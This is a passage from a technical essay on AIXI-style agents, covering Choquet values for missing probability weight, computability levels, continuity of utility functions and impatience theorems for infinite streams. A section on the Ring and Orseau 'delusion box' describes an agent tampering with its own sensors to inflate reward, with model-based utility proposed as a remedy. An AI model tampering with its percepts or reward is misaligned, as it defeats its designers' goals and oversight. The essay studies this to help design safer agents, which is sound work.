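Here ν(u ≥ b) is the weight guaranteed to yield utility of at least b. Weight missing after a prefix counts only if every continuation of that prefix has utility of at least b. If no weight is missing, the Choquet value equals the ordinary expected utility.

In the lamp example, suppose utility is 10 if the lamp is lit and 4 if it is dark. Utility is guaranteed to be at least 4 for all the weight and 10 for 0.5 of it, so the Choquet value is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. Moving the missing 0.2 to the dark lamp gives the same value, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Normalising the weights instead gives 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 = 7.75.

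The Choquet integral always assigns missing weight to the worst continuation. Let m(x) be the greatest lower bound on the utilities of all complete histories that begin with x. The weight L(x) that goes missing after x counts towards ν(u ≥ b) for every b up to m(x) and for no higher b. It therefore adds L(x) × m(x) to the integral. The Choquet value is

(sum over all prefixes x of L(x) × m(x)) + (the contribution of histories that never stop).

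We can also describe the agent as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that gives each stopped history the lowest utility of any of its infinite continuations. Wyeth and Hutter also cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem that the Choquet value is the lowest expected utility under any of the candidate distributions.

If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals AIXI's original value, so the two interpretations lead to the same actions.

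The death interpretation and the Choquet integral can give different values for other goals. Suppose an agent wants to delay harm for as long as possible, and utility is 1 − 0.9^(n−1) if the first harm comes on day n and 1 if no harm ever comes. Under the death interpretation, we have to choose a utility for histories that end. If we give 1 to a history that ends without harm, the agent has a reason to end its history early. The Choquet integral instead gives the missing weight the utility of harm on the next day. If 0.2 of the weight goes missing after ten harmless days, it adds 0.2 to the value under the death interpretation with this choice, but only 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 0.13, to the Choquet value.

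### A perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter compare the death interpretation with the Choquet integral in an environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time no percept arrives and the history stops. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

An agent that always takes the safe action gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. One that always takes the risky action receives its reward on step t with probability 2^−t. Under the death interpretation, the risky policy is worth

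2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe.

For the Choquet value, suppose that the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. With probability 2^−(n+1), the history stops after exactly n rewards. By then, the agent has collected 2 × (1 − 2^−n). The worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, which adds 2^−n, for a total of 2 − 2^−n. The average over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on is

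1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 3/2 + 1/8 × 7/4 + … = 4/3.

The agent now prefers the risky policy. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value is higher here but don't calculate it.

| Treatment of missing weight | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
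| Normalisation | 2 | 1 |

An awkward feature of the Choquet integral is that the agent's choice depends on which percepts its designer lists, including percepts that never occur. In the third row, neither action ever gives a reward of 0, but listing 0 as a possible reward makes the agent choose the safe action. If the lowest listed reward is r, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2r/3, which exceeds 1 only if r is above 1/2.

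Under the death interpretation, the agent's choice depends instead on the zero point of the rewards. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one is worth 1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy. With the Choquet integral, the same change lowers both values by 1 and does not change the choice.

### Whether to assume the worst

Ignorance about what follows doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2, that assumption doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the risky policy is worth between 4/3 and 2, which is more than 1, however we distribute the missing weight. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the range is from 2/3 to 2, and the choice depends on how pessimistic the agent is.

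Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism but gives a possible technical one. If a program can compute the worst continuation of a simple prefix, there is a short program that behaves normally up to that prefix and then produces this continuation. The universal prior gives this short program substantial weight, so AIXI already accounts for the worst continuation. But the same is true of the best continuation if a program can compute it. The argument therefore supports a rule that considers both extremes.

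A comment on Wyeth's post defends some pessimism on other grounds. An agent can't steer events it can't predict, so those events will turn out about average, which is much worse than what a powerful optimiser can achieve elsewhere. This is a reason to give missing weight an average utility, but not the lowest.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a well-justified normalisation instead. Solomonoff's normalisation gives the missing weight to the programs that still make predictions. Wyeth reports that the normalised mixture can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence, which the unnormalised mixture can't do.

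*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) studies semimeasures that predict bits one at a time, each from a new input and everything before it. One of the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below is maximal, meaning every other one in that class is at most a constant multiple of it. AIXI is one application. The result concerns prediction, so it doesn't settle how an agent should value the weight missing from a semimeasure.

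### What continuity contributes

Wyeth and Hutter assume that utility is continuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists. This assumption excludes some utility functions, such as one that assigns 1 − 1/t to first pressing a button on day t and 0 to never pressing it. With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also makes utility bounded, which rules out the infinite expected utilities in de Blanc's theorem.

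If histories can stop, continuity also requires the utility of stopping after n steps of an infinite history to converge to the utility of the whole history as n grows. For example, a continuous utility function can't assign utility 1 to every history that stops without a button press and utility 0 to the infinite history without one.

By the main computability theorem, the highest attainable Choquet value is lower semicomputable if u is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, and a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below. Under the same conditions on u, the Choquet value of any given policy is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate from below the probabilities of history prefixes under that policy.

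To see why, let u(x) be the utility of a history that stops after x, and let x′ be x without its last step. By continuity, we can write the value of a policy as

u(empty history) + sum over all other prefixes x of ν^π(x) × (u(x) − u(x′)).

Each term is the probability of reaching x multiplied by the change in utility at x's last step. For discounted rewards, this change is γ_t × r_t, which gives AIXI's original formula.

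If u never falls as the history grows, raising the estimate of any probability can only raise the value. The Choquet integral meets this condition because its u(x) is m(x), the lowest utility still possible after x, and another step can only rule out some continuations. A program can also approximate m(x) from below, because for any threshold below m(x), finitely many longer prefixes are enough to confirm that every continuation of x has utility above the threshold. To approximate the highest attainable value, the program tries more and more policies and keeps the best result so far.

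This argument fails for negative rewards under the death interpretation, because raising the estimated probability of a loss lowers the estimated value. If all rewards are zero or negative, a program can approximate the value only from above. If some are positive and others negative, the estimate may move in both directions. The Choquet value doesn't have this problem if the discount factors are computable, because we can add a constant to make every utility nonnegative, approximate the value from below and then subtract the constant.

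The theorem applies before the agent has observed anything. Once it has observed a prefix, its expected utility is a quotient, and the estimate of the denominator also rises over time. But the denominator is the same for every policy, so the agent can ignore it when comparing policies. Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy that is best at the start remains best afterward, except after prefixes with probability 0.

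Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and "not very deep". In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls their work an early conference paper without complete proofs and advises most people to wait for a fuller journal version. Wyeth also doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

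A program that can approximate the best attainable value from below may still be unable to find the best action. Leike and Hutter use a series of levels to measure how uncomputable various agents are. Level 1 is what an ordinary program can compute. Level 2 is what a program can compute in the limit, or equivalently with an oracle for the halting problem. At each further level, the program has an oracle for the halting problem of machines one level down. The table gives the lowest level at which they show that a suitable policy exists, for discounted rewards between 0 and 1.

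| Agent | Optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never loses weight | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Knows an environment that may lose weight | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with its older value formula | Level 4 | Level 3 |

For the agent in the first row, the discount factors must also be computable.

The last row refers to a formula from Hutter's 2005 book, which counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the history stops, while another gives 0.01 and then the history continues forever with rewards of 0. The older formula values the first action at 0, so the agent takes the second and gets 0.01 instead of 1. The usual formula avoids this mistake by counting rewards as they arrive, which also lowers the level by one.

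Optimal policies are a level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than epsilon-optimal ones, again because no finite amount of computation can show that two actions are tied in value.

Leike and Hutter build an environment in which recognising a tie is very hard. In a simplified version, one action gives a reward of 1 forever. After the other action, the environment picks a whole number at random, with a positive probability for each, and runs a given program on it. If the program halts, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise, the agent receives no more percepts. No steps pass for the agent while the program runs. The two actions are equally good exactly if the program halts on every whole number, so an optimal agent that breaks ties in favour of the second action takes that action exactly in this case. No program can determine for every given program whether it halts on every whole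 number, even in the limit.

An epsilon-optimal agent can ignore numbers whose total probability is small. It only has to find out whether the program halts on each of the finitely many remaining numbers, which an algorithm can do in the limit. But the agent must also prevent small losses from adding up over time. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance at every step, which isn't quite enough, but the result holds if the tolerance shrinks, for example by halving at each step from ε/2.

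The same result holds for any computable utility function if the agent uses the Choquet value. For any tolerance, some finite horizon determines the utility to within that tolerance, so the agent can approximate the value using finitely many prefixes. A program can approximate the probabilities of these prefixes in the limit.

No AIXI policy is computable, whichever universal programming language defines the prior. If one were, we could write an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, but a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI eventually expects its own policy to earn less than w. But any other action has an expected value of at least w, since the environment matches everything AIXI has observed and its weight therefore never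 falls below w. AIXI would therefore choose another action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is AIXI's.

For some universal languages, even an epsilon-optimal AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter build a prior that gives a large weight to an environment where the agent chooses between a reward of 1/2 forever and a reward of 1 that arrives only if a given program halts. Any policy whose value is within 1/9 of the best solves the halting problem, as in the earlier lamp example.

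Leike and Hutter conclude that an exactly optimal AIXI isn't limit computable. For AIXI with the usual value formula, however, their lower bound shows only that, for some languages, the agent is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which is consistent with level 2. Their proof that an agent needs more than level 2 concerns an agent that knows an environment like the one with the random whole number.

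An epsilon-optimal AIXI is limit computable, which Leike and Hutter require of an ideal agent, but it may perform badly in its actual environment. AIXI's beliefs about the results of its own policy become accurate, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior.

Tor Lattimore designed a different agent, BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough about its environment and otherwise acts like AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a limit computable version. If the discount factors meet certain conditions, its average shortfall from the best attainable value converges to zero in every computable environment.

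## Whether values should depend only on what can be observed

Wyeth and Hutter assume a continuous utility function because it guarantees a best policy. Another argument for continuity is that an agent that builds its concepts from observations should base its values on observations too. On any given day, the agent can see whether someone presses the button, but it can never see that nobody will. While the button stays unpressed, "not yet" and "never" look the same, so on this argument utility should not drop from 1 to 0 between them.

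### Properties that finite observation can confirm

Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies continuity, makes this argument precise. A set of histories is open if every history in it has a finite prefix that guarantees membership. The set of histories with at least one press is open, because the record up to the first press guarantees membership. The set that contains only the "never pressed" history is not open, because a press could still follow any finite prefix of that history.

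Computer scientists read open sets as the properties that an observer can confirm. Vickers (2008), in *Issues of logic, algebra and topology in ontology*, credits the ideas behind this reading to Samson Abramsky and to Smyth, whose *Power Domains and Predicate Transformers* (1983) took a topological view of programs. Vickers illustrates the reading with a trip to the zoo. We can show that lions exist by finding one, but failing to see one doesn't show that there are none, since the lions may be asleep out of sight. For the same reason, no number of brown lions confirms that all lions are brown. The logic that Vickers studies therefore has "and", "or" and "there is", but no "not" or "for all".

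We can join infinitely many observable properties with "or" and still have an observable property, but with "and" we can join only finitely many. Jessica Taylor's post *Topological metaphysics* (2020) explains that we verify an infinite "or" by showing that one part is true. A single press confirms "press on day 1, or on day 2, and so on". We would need infinitely many observations to confirm "press on day 1, and on day 2, and so on".

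A utility function is continuous if, for every number r, finite observation can confirm "utility is above r" and "utility is below r" whenever either is true. For the button function, an observer can confirm that utility is above 1/2 but not that it is below 1/2.

Simpson (2003), in *Towards a Convenient Category of Topological Domains*, uses the same idea to argue that any conversion of one kind of data into another must be continuous. Suppose a machine turns an input sequence into an output sequence. If we can confirm that an output has some property, we can also confirm that an input leads to such an output, by running the machine and observing its output. Simpson calls continuity an abstraction of computability that needs no notion of algorithm.

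The abstraction ignores whether a program can confirm a property. For example, the property "the first press comes on a day n for which program n never halts" is open, because the day of the first press settles it. But no program can confirm it in every case where it holds, since that would require confirming that programs never halt. Taylor mentions a narrower version of the theory, which allows an infinite "or" only if a program can list its parts. This version excludes the example but keeps "press at some point".

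### From observable concepts to continuous values

On its own, this reading of topology supports lower semicontinuity but not continuity. It allows the button function, which gives utility 1 exactly when "press at some point" applies, because that concept is built from observations by an infinite "or". To exclude the function, we have to add that an observer must be able to confirm failure as well as success.

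An agent that accepts only observable formulas can still hypothesize that something will never happen. Vickers distinguishes formulas, which describe observations, from axioms, which work like scientific hypotheses. An axiom need not be verifiable, but an observation may refute it. For example, the axiom "If anyone presses the button, a contradiction follows" means that nobody ever presses it. The agent can adopt this axiom and drop it at the first press.

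Taylor reaches a similar result by contrasting two approaches to topology. Point-set topology starts with possible worlds and then specifies what someone could observe about them. Locale theory, which Taylor associates with Jeffrey's theory of value, starts with verifiable propositions and the logical relations between them. We can recover possible worlds from a locale by treating each world as the consistent set of verifiable propositions true in it. For records of the button, one such set contains "no press on day n" for every n. An agent that starts from observations therefore still arrives at the endless history without a press.

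Taylor warns against distinguishing worlds that agree on every verifiable proposition, because we may then be positing things we can't even refer to. This standard doesn't exclude the button function, because "press on day 50" and "never press" differ observably on day 50. Continuity excludes differences in utility that persist no matter how late two histories observably diverge.

### Lotteries that look alike

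Economists have derived continuity from an axiom about preferences over lotteries on histories, without mentioning programs or concepts. A sequence of lotteries converges weakly to a limit if the probability of every prefix converges to its probability under the limit. Over any fixed number of days, observation can then barely distinguish the later lotteries from the limit. The axiom requires that if every lottery in such a sequence is at least as good as a lottery Q, the limit is too, and likewise for "at most as good".

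Jean-Michel Grandmont proved in 1972 that this axiom, together with the usual axioms of expected utility, makes the utility function continuous and bounded.

To see why u must be continuous, suppose histories h₁, h₂, … converge to h, but their utilities all exceed u(h) by at least some fixed d > 0. Getting h_n for certain is a lottery, and these lotteries converge weakly to getting h for certain. Mixing h with h₁ in the right proportion gives a lottery Q worth u(h) + d/2. Every h_n is better than Q, so by the axiom h must be at least as good as Q. But h is worth less than Q, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out utilities that stay below u(h) by a fixed amount.

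Boundedness is a separate condition only if there are infinitely many possible symbols. Suppose utility depends on the number that a dial shows and has no upper limit. Let h₀ be a history with utility 0, and let h_n have utility at least n. Lottery n gives h_n with probability 1/n and h₀ otherwise, so it is worth at least 1. These lotteries converge to the lottery that gives h₀ for certain. Each of them is better than a lottery worth 1/2, so the axiom requires h₀ to be at least as good as that lottery, but h₀ is worth 0. The argument for a lower limit is similar.

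An agent with the button function violates Grandmont's axiom, although it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Pressing the button with certainty on day n has utility 1 for every n, but as n grows, these lotteries converge weakly to never pressing, which has utility 0.

I doubt that this gives anyone who wants the button pressed a reason to change their mind. When the lotteries are certain outcomes, the axiom only requires that preferences not jump at the limit, which is the point in dispute. The argument for boundedness is stronger. In the dial example, the lotteries approach their limit in every respect, because the chance of getting anything other than h₀ shrinks to zero. An agent that accepted the axiom only for this kind of convergence would need a bounded utility function, but that function could still jump, as the button function does. To derive continuity, we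 must also treat lotteries as close when they differ only in the remote future.

### Caring about more than percepts

A stricter view is that utility should depend only on the agent's percepts. De Blanc pointed out that people care about their families, not just about their perceptions of them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a similar example. Hibbard can't see or hear his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness still matters to him, and he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they are.

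An agent that values only percepts has a reason to tamper with them. Hibbard describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" that replaces what its sensors report with whatever it likes. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step if it uses a working box and an average of r without it. Let p be the agent's probability that the box works. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most

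r × p + (1 − p),

where the last term generously assumes a full reward if there is no working box. The agent therefore uses the box if p is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.8, this is about 0.83. By experimenting with a real box, the agent can raise p as close to 1 as it likes, so it eventually prefers delusion. Ring and Orseau argue that agents which seek a goal in their observations, or try to predict them correctly, would use the box too. Hibbard notes that their arguments fall short of complete proofs.

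The objection to making values depend only on percepts doesn't count against requiring them to be continuous. A continuous utility function can take a record of what happens in the world as its input, including things the agent never sees. For example, the reductive utility functions in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* are continuous in the facts about the universe, and they can depend on facts that no one observes.

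### Utility over programs

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes that an agent assign utility to each pair of a program for the world and a sequence of actions. Alex Mennen argues that these determine everything that happens. In Heinisch's earlier variant, utility also depends on actions, so a designer could penalise those that look like tampering. But the penalties would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them.

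In Mennen's version, the value of a policy is

the sum over all programs q of 2^−(length of q) × U(q, the actions the policy takes in q).

After the agent has made some observations, the sum includes only programs that would have produced them. Suppose a camera shows a lit lamp. In one program the lamp is lit, and in another the agent has put a photograph of a lit lamp in front of the camera. The percepts are the same, but U can be 1 for the first program and 0 for the second, so the agent gains nothing by using the photograph.

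The agent can also value things it will never observe. Suppose it is about to leave its family forever and can sacrifice a little comfort to give them some money. It has a reason to do so if U depends on what happens to the family inside each program, but not if U depends only on the agent's own percepts.

The drawback is that observation can't correct some of the agent's beliefs. Suppose program A continues to simulate the family when the agent leaves the room, while program B deletes them and recreates them with suitable memories whenever the agent returns. Both programs produce the same percepts, so no observation changes their relative weights. If B is ten bits longer, A remains 1,024 times as probable forever. Taylor warns against this kind of distinction, but most people would think it matters a great deal whether their family exists between visits, so I would sooner reject the warning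 than the preference.

Mennen's proposal still needs continuity. Without it, an agent that acts forever may find that pressing the button a day later is always better. Mennen therefore assumes that, for each program, utility is continuous in the sequence of actions, and proves that a best policy exists if utility is also bounded.

The proof allows each program to have its own horizon. If a sequence of policies converges to a limit, then for each program the utilities of the policies eventually stay within ε/2 of the utility of the limit. This may take much longer for some programs than for others, but the total weight of the programs for which it takes more than N steps shrinks to zero as N grows. Because utility is bounded, these programs change the expected utility by less than ε/2 when N is large.

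The assumption requires utility to be continuous only in the agent's actions, so it allows some goals that continuity over histories excludes. One example is a utility of 1 if a lamp in another galaxy ever lights and 0 otherwise. If nothing the agent does affects the lamp, this utility is constant in the agent's actions and therefore continuous in them. The assumption still excludes the goal of pressing a button at some point if the agent controls the button.

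### Utility over a learned model

Mennen's U has to find a family inside an arbitrary program. Hibbard divides this work into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's states. Since the designer doesn't know the model in advance, the utility function contains specifications, such as "John Smith is healthy", which an algorithm matches to parts of the model. If the agent is uncertain about part of the model, it averages over the possibilities. When it is 90% sure that the dogs are happy, and their happiness is worth 1, it counts 0.9.

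In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three hidden on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes 1 if the previous values of r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent's two sensors show s and v, unless the agent sets the readings itself, which serves as a delusion box. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses r, which neither sensor shows.

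An agent that leaves its sensors alone can always guess correctly, because it saw s one step earlier. If it sets the readings itself, it has to extrapolate from the last values it saw. Its guess is certain to be right at the next step and 99% likely to be right at the two after that, but errors accumulate and its accuracy falls towards 50%. The agent therefore gains nothing from using the box. Hibbard proves this for the example but not for agents in general. He also points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned the model can predict everything without observing it, so it no longer has a reason to protect its sensors.

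If a specification matches nothing in the model, or several things at once, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard therefore says that the method can't work for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. He expects it to work for agents in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of things exist.

Hibbard's function takes the record of actions and observations as its input. At each step, the agent calculates a utility between 0 and 1 from the record so far. The utility of a complete history is the discounted sum of these values, so it is continuous. It is also computable if the discount factors and their total are computable, the model is of a suitable finite type, and the learning and matching algorithms always halt. An agent can therefore care about dogs it can't see and still have a continuous, computable utility function over its own history. It is protected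 from delusion because it treats percepts as evidence about the dogs instead of valuing them for themselves.

### Utility over computations

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism makes utility depend on which computations the universe runs and what they output. An agent that cares about its family would then value a collection of computations, wherever they run and whether or not it observes them. The agent can keep the same values when it adopts a new physical theory, since different theories can describe a universe that runs the same computations. It calculates expected utility in the infra-Bayesian way, by taking the lowest value across a set of probability distributions.

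In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy names the monotonicity principle as this approach's main caveat. Under the principle, an agent can prefer one output of a computation to another, but it can't prefer that a computation not run. This rules out, for example, preferring that a simulated mind not exist rather than live in torment. The restriction resembles the one in Vickers's logic, where observers can confirm that something exists but not that it doesn't. It is harder to accept as a condition on values than continuity is, because wanting to prevent suffering is much more common than wanting a button pressed at some unspecified time.

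### Changing the encoding

Whether a utility function is continuous depends on how we represent its input. If the input is the program that generates the history, the button function is continuous, because a program is a finite text and reading all of it gives us all the information that determines utility. But the function is still uncomputable, because evaluating it for every program would solve the halting problem.

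A utility program that reads source code can do better than one that reads only the record, because it can return 0 at once if the code is plainly a loop that prints zeros. But if the utility program always halts and gives the same utility to any two programs that generate the same history, its results are still continuous over the histories that programs can generate, by the theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield. A computable utility function over programs can avoid this constraint only by sometimes giving different utilities to programs with the same history. Doing so makes sense for programs A and B, which differ in what happens to the family, but not when all that matters is whether the record contains a press.

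We could also put an extra symbol at the start of the record, 1 if there is ever a press and 0 if there isn't. A program then needs to read only this symbol. Or we could define just two possible outcomes, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", and then the utility function is a table with two rows.

| Input to the button function | Continuous? | Computable? | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
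| The record, day by day | No | No | Confirming that there will never be a press |
| The program that generates the record | Yes | No | Working out whether the program ever presses |
| The record with an extra symbol at the start | Yes | Yes | Writing the extra symbol on day 1 |
| One of two outcomes | Yes | Yes | Working out the probability of each outcome |

Suppose an agent could convert the daily record into a new encoding one symbol at a time, so that each new symbol depended on finitely many days. If utility were continuous in the new encoding, finitely many symbols would determine it to within any given tolerance, and so would the finitely many days those symbols depend on. Utility would then already be continuous in the daily record. So any encoding that removes the jump in utility must contain something the agent can't derive from finitely many days.

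Simpson makes a similar point about computability, which in his view always belongs to how we present a mathematical structure, not to the structure itself. The daily record is special only because the agent receives information in that form. Continuity over the daily record is therefore a good test of whether an agent could ever check how well it is doing, but a poor test of what the agent may care about, since the two-outcome table describes the same wish as the button function yet passes.

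## What continuity implies about the far future

In a discussion of the procrastination paradox, Jessica Taylor suggested that we might want a continuous utility function, but questioned whether there is a time t such that a wonderful civilization that lasts t years and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

If utility is continuous, a history in which a civilization lasts forever has nearly the same utility as one in which it dies late enough. The history in which the civilization dies after t years agrees with the endless one for t years. As t grows, these histories converge to the endless one, so their utilities converge to its utility.

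Suppose a civilization that never flourishes has utility 0 and one that flourishes forever has utility 1. By continuity, flourishing for some finite number of years t has utility above 0.99. The agent would therefore prefer t good years for certain to a 99% chance of endless flourishing and a 1% chance of none. Continuity doesn't limit how large t is, so it could be 10^100 years. But if histories use finitely many symbols, there is a single horizon for all histories, and even endless torment that begins after it can't lower utility by more than 0.01.

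A civilization that reaches year t still has a reason to avoid extinction. Its past is fixed by then, and shrinking all the remaining differences in utility by the same factor doesn't change which option is best. Continuity matters when an agent weighs earlier years against later ones.

### Moving one good day

Many people think such trade-offs should be impartial, so that swapping what happens on two days doesn't change the value of a history. Economists call this condition finite anonymity. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) connects it to utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live can't affect the value of their happiness.

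It conflicts with continuity. Let g_n be the history with one good day, on day n, and neutral days otherwise.

1. By impartiality, g_1, g_2, g_3 and so on all have the same utility.
2. These histories converge to the history with no good day.
3. By continuity, the history with no good day also has that utility.
4. But one good day is better than none, which is a contradiction.

Utility jumps down at the limit here, so it isn't upper semicontinuous. If we instead move one bad day later and later in an otherwise good history, utility jumps up at the limit, so it isn't lower semicontinuous either. The button function avoids this upward jump because presses after the first don't change its value.

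A continuous and impartial utility function must be constant. Take a history x in which every symbol occurs infinitely often, and let y be any other history. For any n, we can rearrange finitely many days of x so that its first n days match those of y. The rearranged histories have the same utility as x because the function is impartial. They converge to y as n grows, so by continuity y also has the same utility as x.

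### Impatience theorems in economics

Economists reached similar conclusions without considering programs. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) derived a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of consumption plans, from five postulates. These include continuity, sensitivity to what happens in a single period, and stationarity. Under stationarity, for example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow also prefers one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

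Lauwers presents a 1972 version in which the postulates imply a discounted sum. We can see why if we assume that value is a weighted sum over days. Stationarity means that removing a shared first day doesn't change how two histories compare, so the weights from day 2 onwards must be proportional to those from day 1 onwards. Each weight is then a fixed α times the one before. α must be less than 1, because otherwise an endless series of equally good days would have an infinite total.

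*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) studies impatience under two notions of closeness between streams, which are sequences of daily or generational utilities. Each notion gives "continuous" a different meaning. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Alcantud and Dubey, 2016) defines four distances and summarises what follows if a continuous ranking also satisfies strong Pareto, the condition that one stream is better than another if it is better on some days and worse on none. In the table, a good day has utility 1 and a neutral day has utility 0.

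| Distance between two streams | Distance from g_n to no good day | Complete impartial rankings with strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of daily differences, with day n's divided by 2^n | 2^−n | None is continuous (Diamond) |
| 1 divided by the first day on which they differ | 1/n | None is even lower semicontinuous (Campbell, 1985) |
| Largest difference on any day | 1 | None is continuous (Diamond) |
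| Sum of daily differences, capped at 1 | 1 | Some are continuous (Svensson, 1980) |

With finitely many possible daily utilities, the same sequences converge under the first two distances as under distance by shared prefix, so the proof about one good day applies to both distances. It doesn't apply to the other two, because under those g_n never gets closer to the stream with no good day.

Diamond's result for the largest daily difference requires a continuous range of daily utilities, such as all numbers from 0 to 1. If a day can only be good or neutral, any two different streams are at distance 1, so every ranking is continuous and requiring continuity excludes nothing. Lauwers similarly criticises continuity axioms in general because the choice of distance can make them empty. A limit on what programs can read supports continuity by shared prefix but not continuity in the largest daily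 difference, which needs a separate defence.

Shinotsuka's *Equity, continuity, and myopia* uses the Mackey topology, under which the continuous linear ways of valuing bounded streams are weighted sums with finite total weight. The only preference that is both impartial and continuous in this topology is indifference between all streams, even without assuming a Pareto condition.

### Impartiality without continuity

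Even without continuity, no real-valued utility function can satisfy both strong Pareto and impartiality. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in 2003, and it holds even if each day can only be good or bad.

To see why, suppose a function W satisfies both. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q_1, q_2, q_3 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x_r be the stream in which day n is good exactly when q_n is less than r. Let y_r be the same stream with one bad day made good. Then W(y_r) is greater than W(x_r), so there is a gap between the two values.

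If s is larger than r, the stream x_s has infinitely many good days that are bad in x_r. We can move the extra good day in y_r to one of these days without changing the stream's value, and the result is worse than x_s. So W(x_s) is greater than W(y_r), and the gaps for r and s don't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

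A weaker Pareto condition can be compatible with impartiality and a form of continuity. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a condition under which one stream must rank above another if no day is worse and all but finitely many are better. If days are only good or bad, their construction ranks streams by the number of bad days, which we can represent by giving a stream with m bad days utility 2^−m and a stream with infinitely many utility 0. This function is impartial and upper semicontinuous, and a program can approximate it from above by starting at 1 and halving its estimate at each bad day. However, a stream with one bad day in every hundred is no better than a stream with 99 in every hundred, since both have utility 0.

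Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a function of this kind exists exactly when the possible daily utilities contain no subset ordered like the integers, which have neither a lowest nor a highest member. The numbers from 0 to 1 contain such a subset, for example …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. When the utilities contain such a subset, rankings that satisfy both conditions exist, but all are non-constructive.

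Another option is to leave some streams unranked. Alcantud and Dubey construct a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous even under the first distance in the table. It never prefers moving a good day earlier. They multiply the utility of each day i by i and then, for each k, add up the first k results. One stream is at least as good as another if none of its sums is lower than the other's. A good day on day 1 gives a sum of 1 for every k, while a good day on day 2 gives 0 for k = 1 and 2 from then on. The ranking doesn't compare these two streams, so it can't guide an agent that must choose between them.

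### How much weight the future can have

Continuity requires very late years to matter little, but it doesn't determine when the decline begins. If the value of each year lies between 0 and 1, any weighted sum of these values is continuous as long as the weights have a finite total, so the first million years can all have equal weight.

With a yearly discount factor of 0.9999, the fraction of the total weight that remains after n years is 0.9999^n. This falls to 1% after about 46,000 years. Weights can also shrink more slowly than any geometric discounting allows. For example, give year t the weight

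k / ((t + k − 1) × (t + k)), where k = 1,000,000.

The total weight is 1, and k / (k + n) of it remains after n years. If k is one million, half the weight comes after the first million years, and the last 1% begins after 99 million years. Year 1 counts only about 0.2% more than year 1,000.

The shape of the decline can matter more than its speed. In an example from Lauwers, a society depends on a forest. It can use the forest sustainably and have a utility of 0.25 every year. Or it can let the forest grow for n years with a utility of 0.1, cut it at full capacity for n years with a utility of 1, and have 0 forever after. With a discount factor β and weights scaled to add up to 1, the second plan is worth

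0.1 + 0.9 × β^n − β^(2n).

This is highest when β^n is 0.45, where it equals 0.3025. The society therefore destroys the forest, and a discount factor closer to 1 only delays the destruction. With β = 0.9999, the best n is about 7,985, so the forest lasts about 16,000 years.

With the slower weights, no plan of this kind is worth more than about 0.217, so the society keeps the forest. Continuity therefore doesn't require destroying it. The slower weights violate stationarity, because the relative weight of two successive years depends on how far away they are. But this doesn't make the society change its plans later, as long as each weight stays attached to its calendar year.

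### Surviving forever

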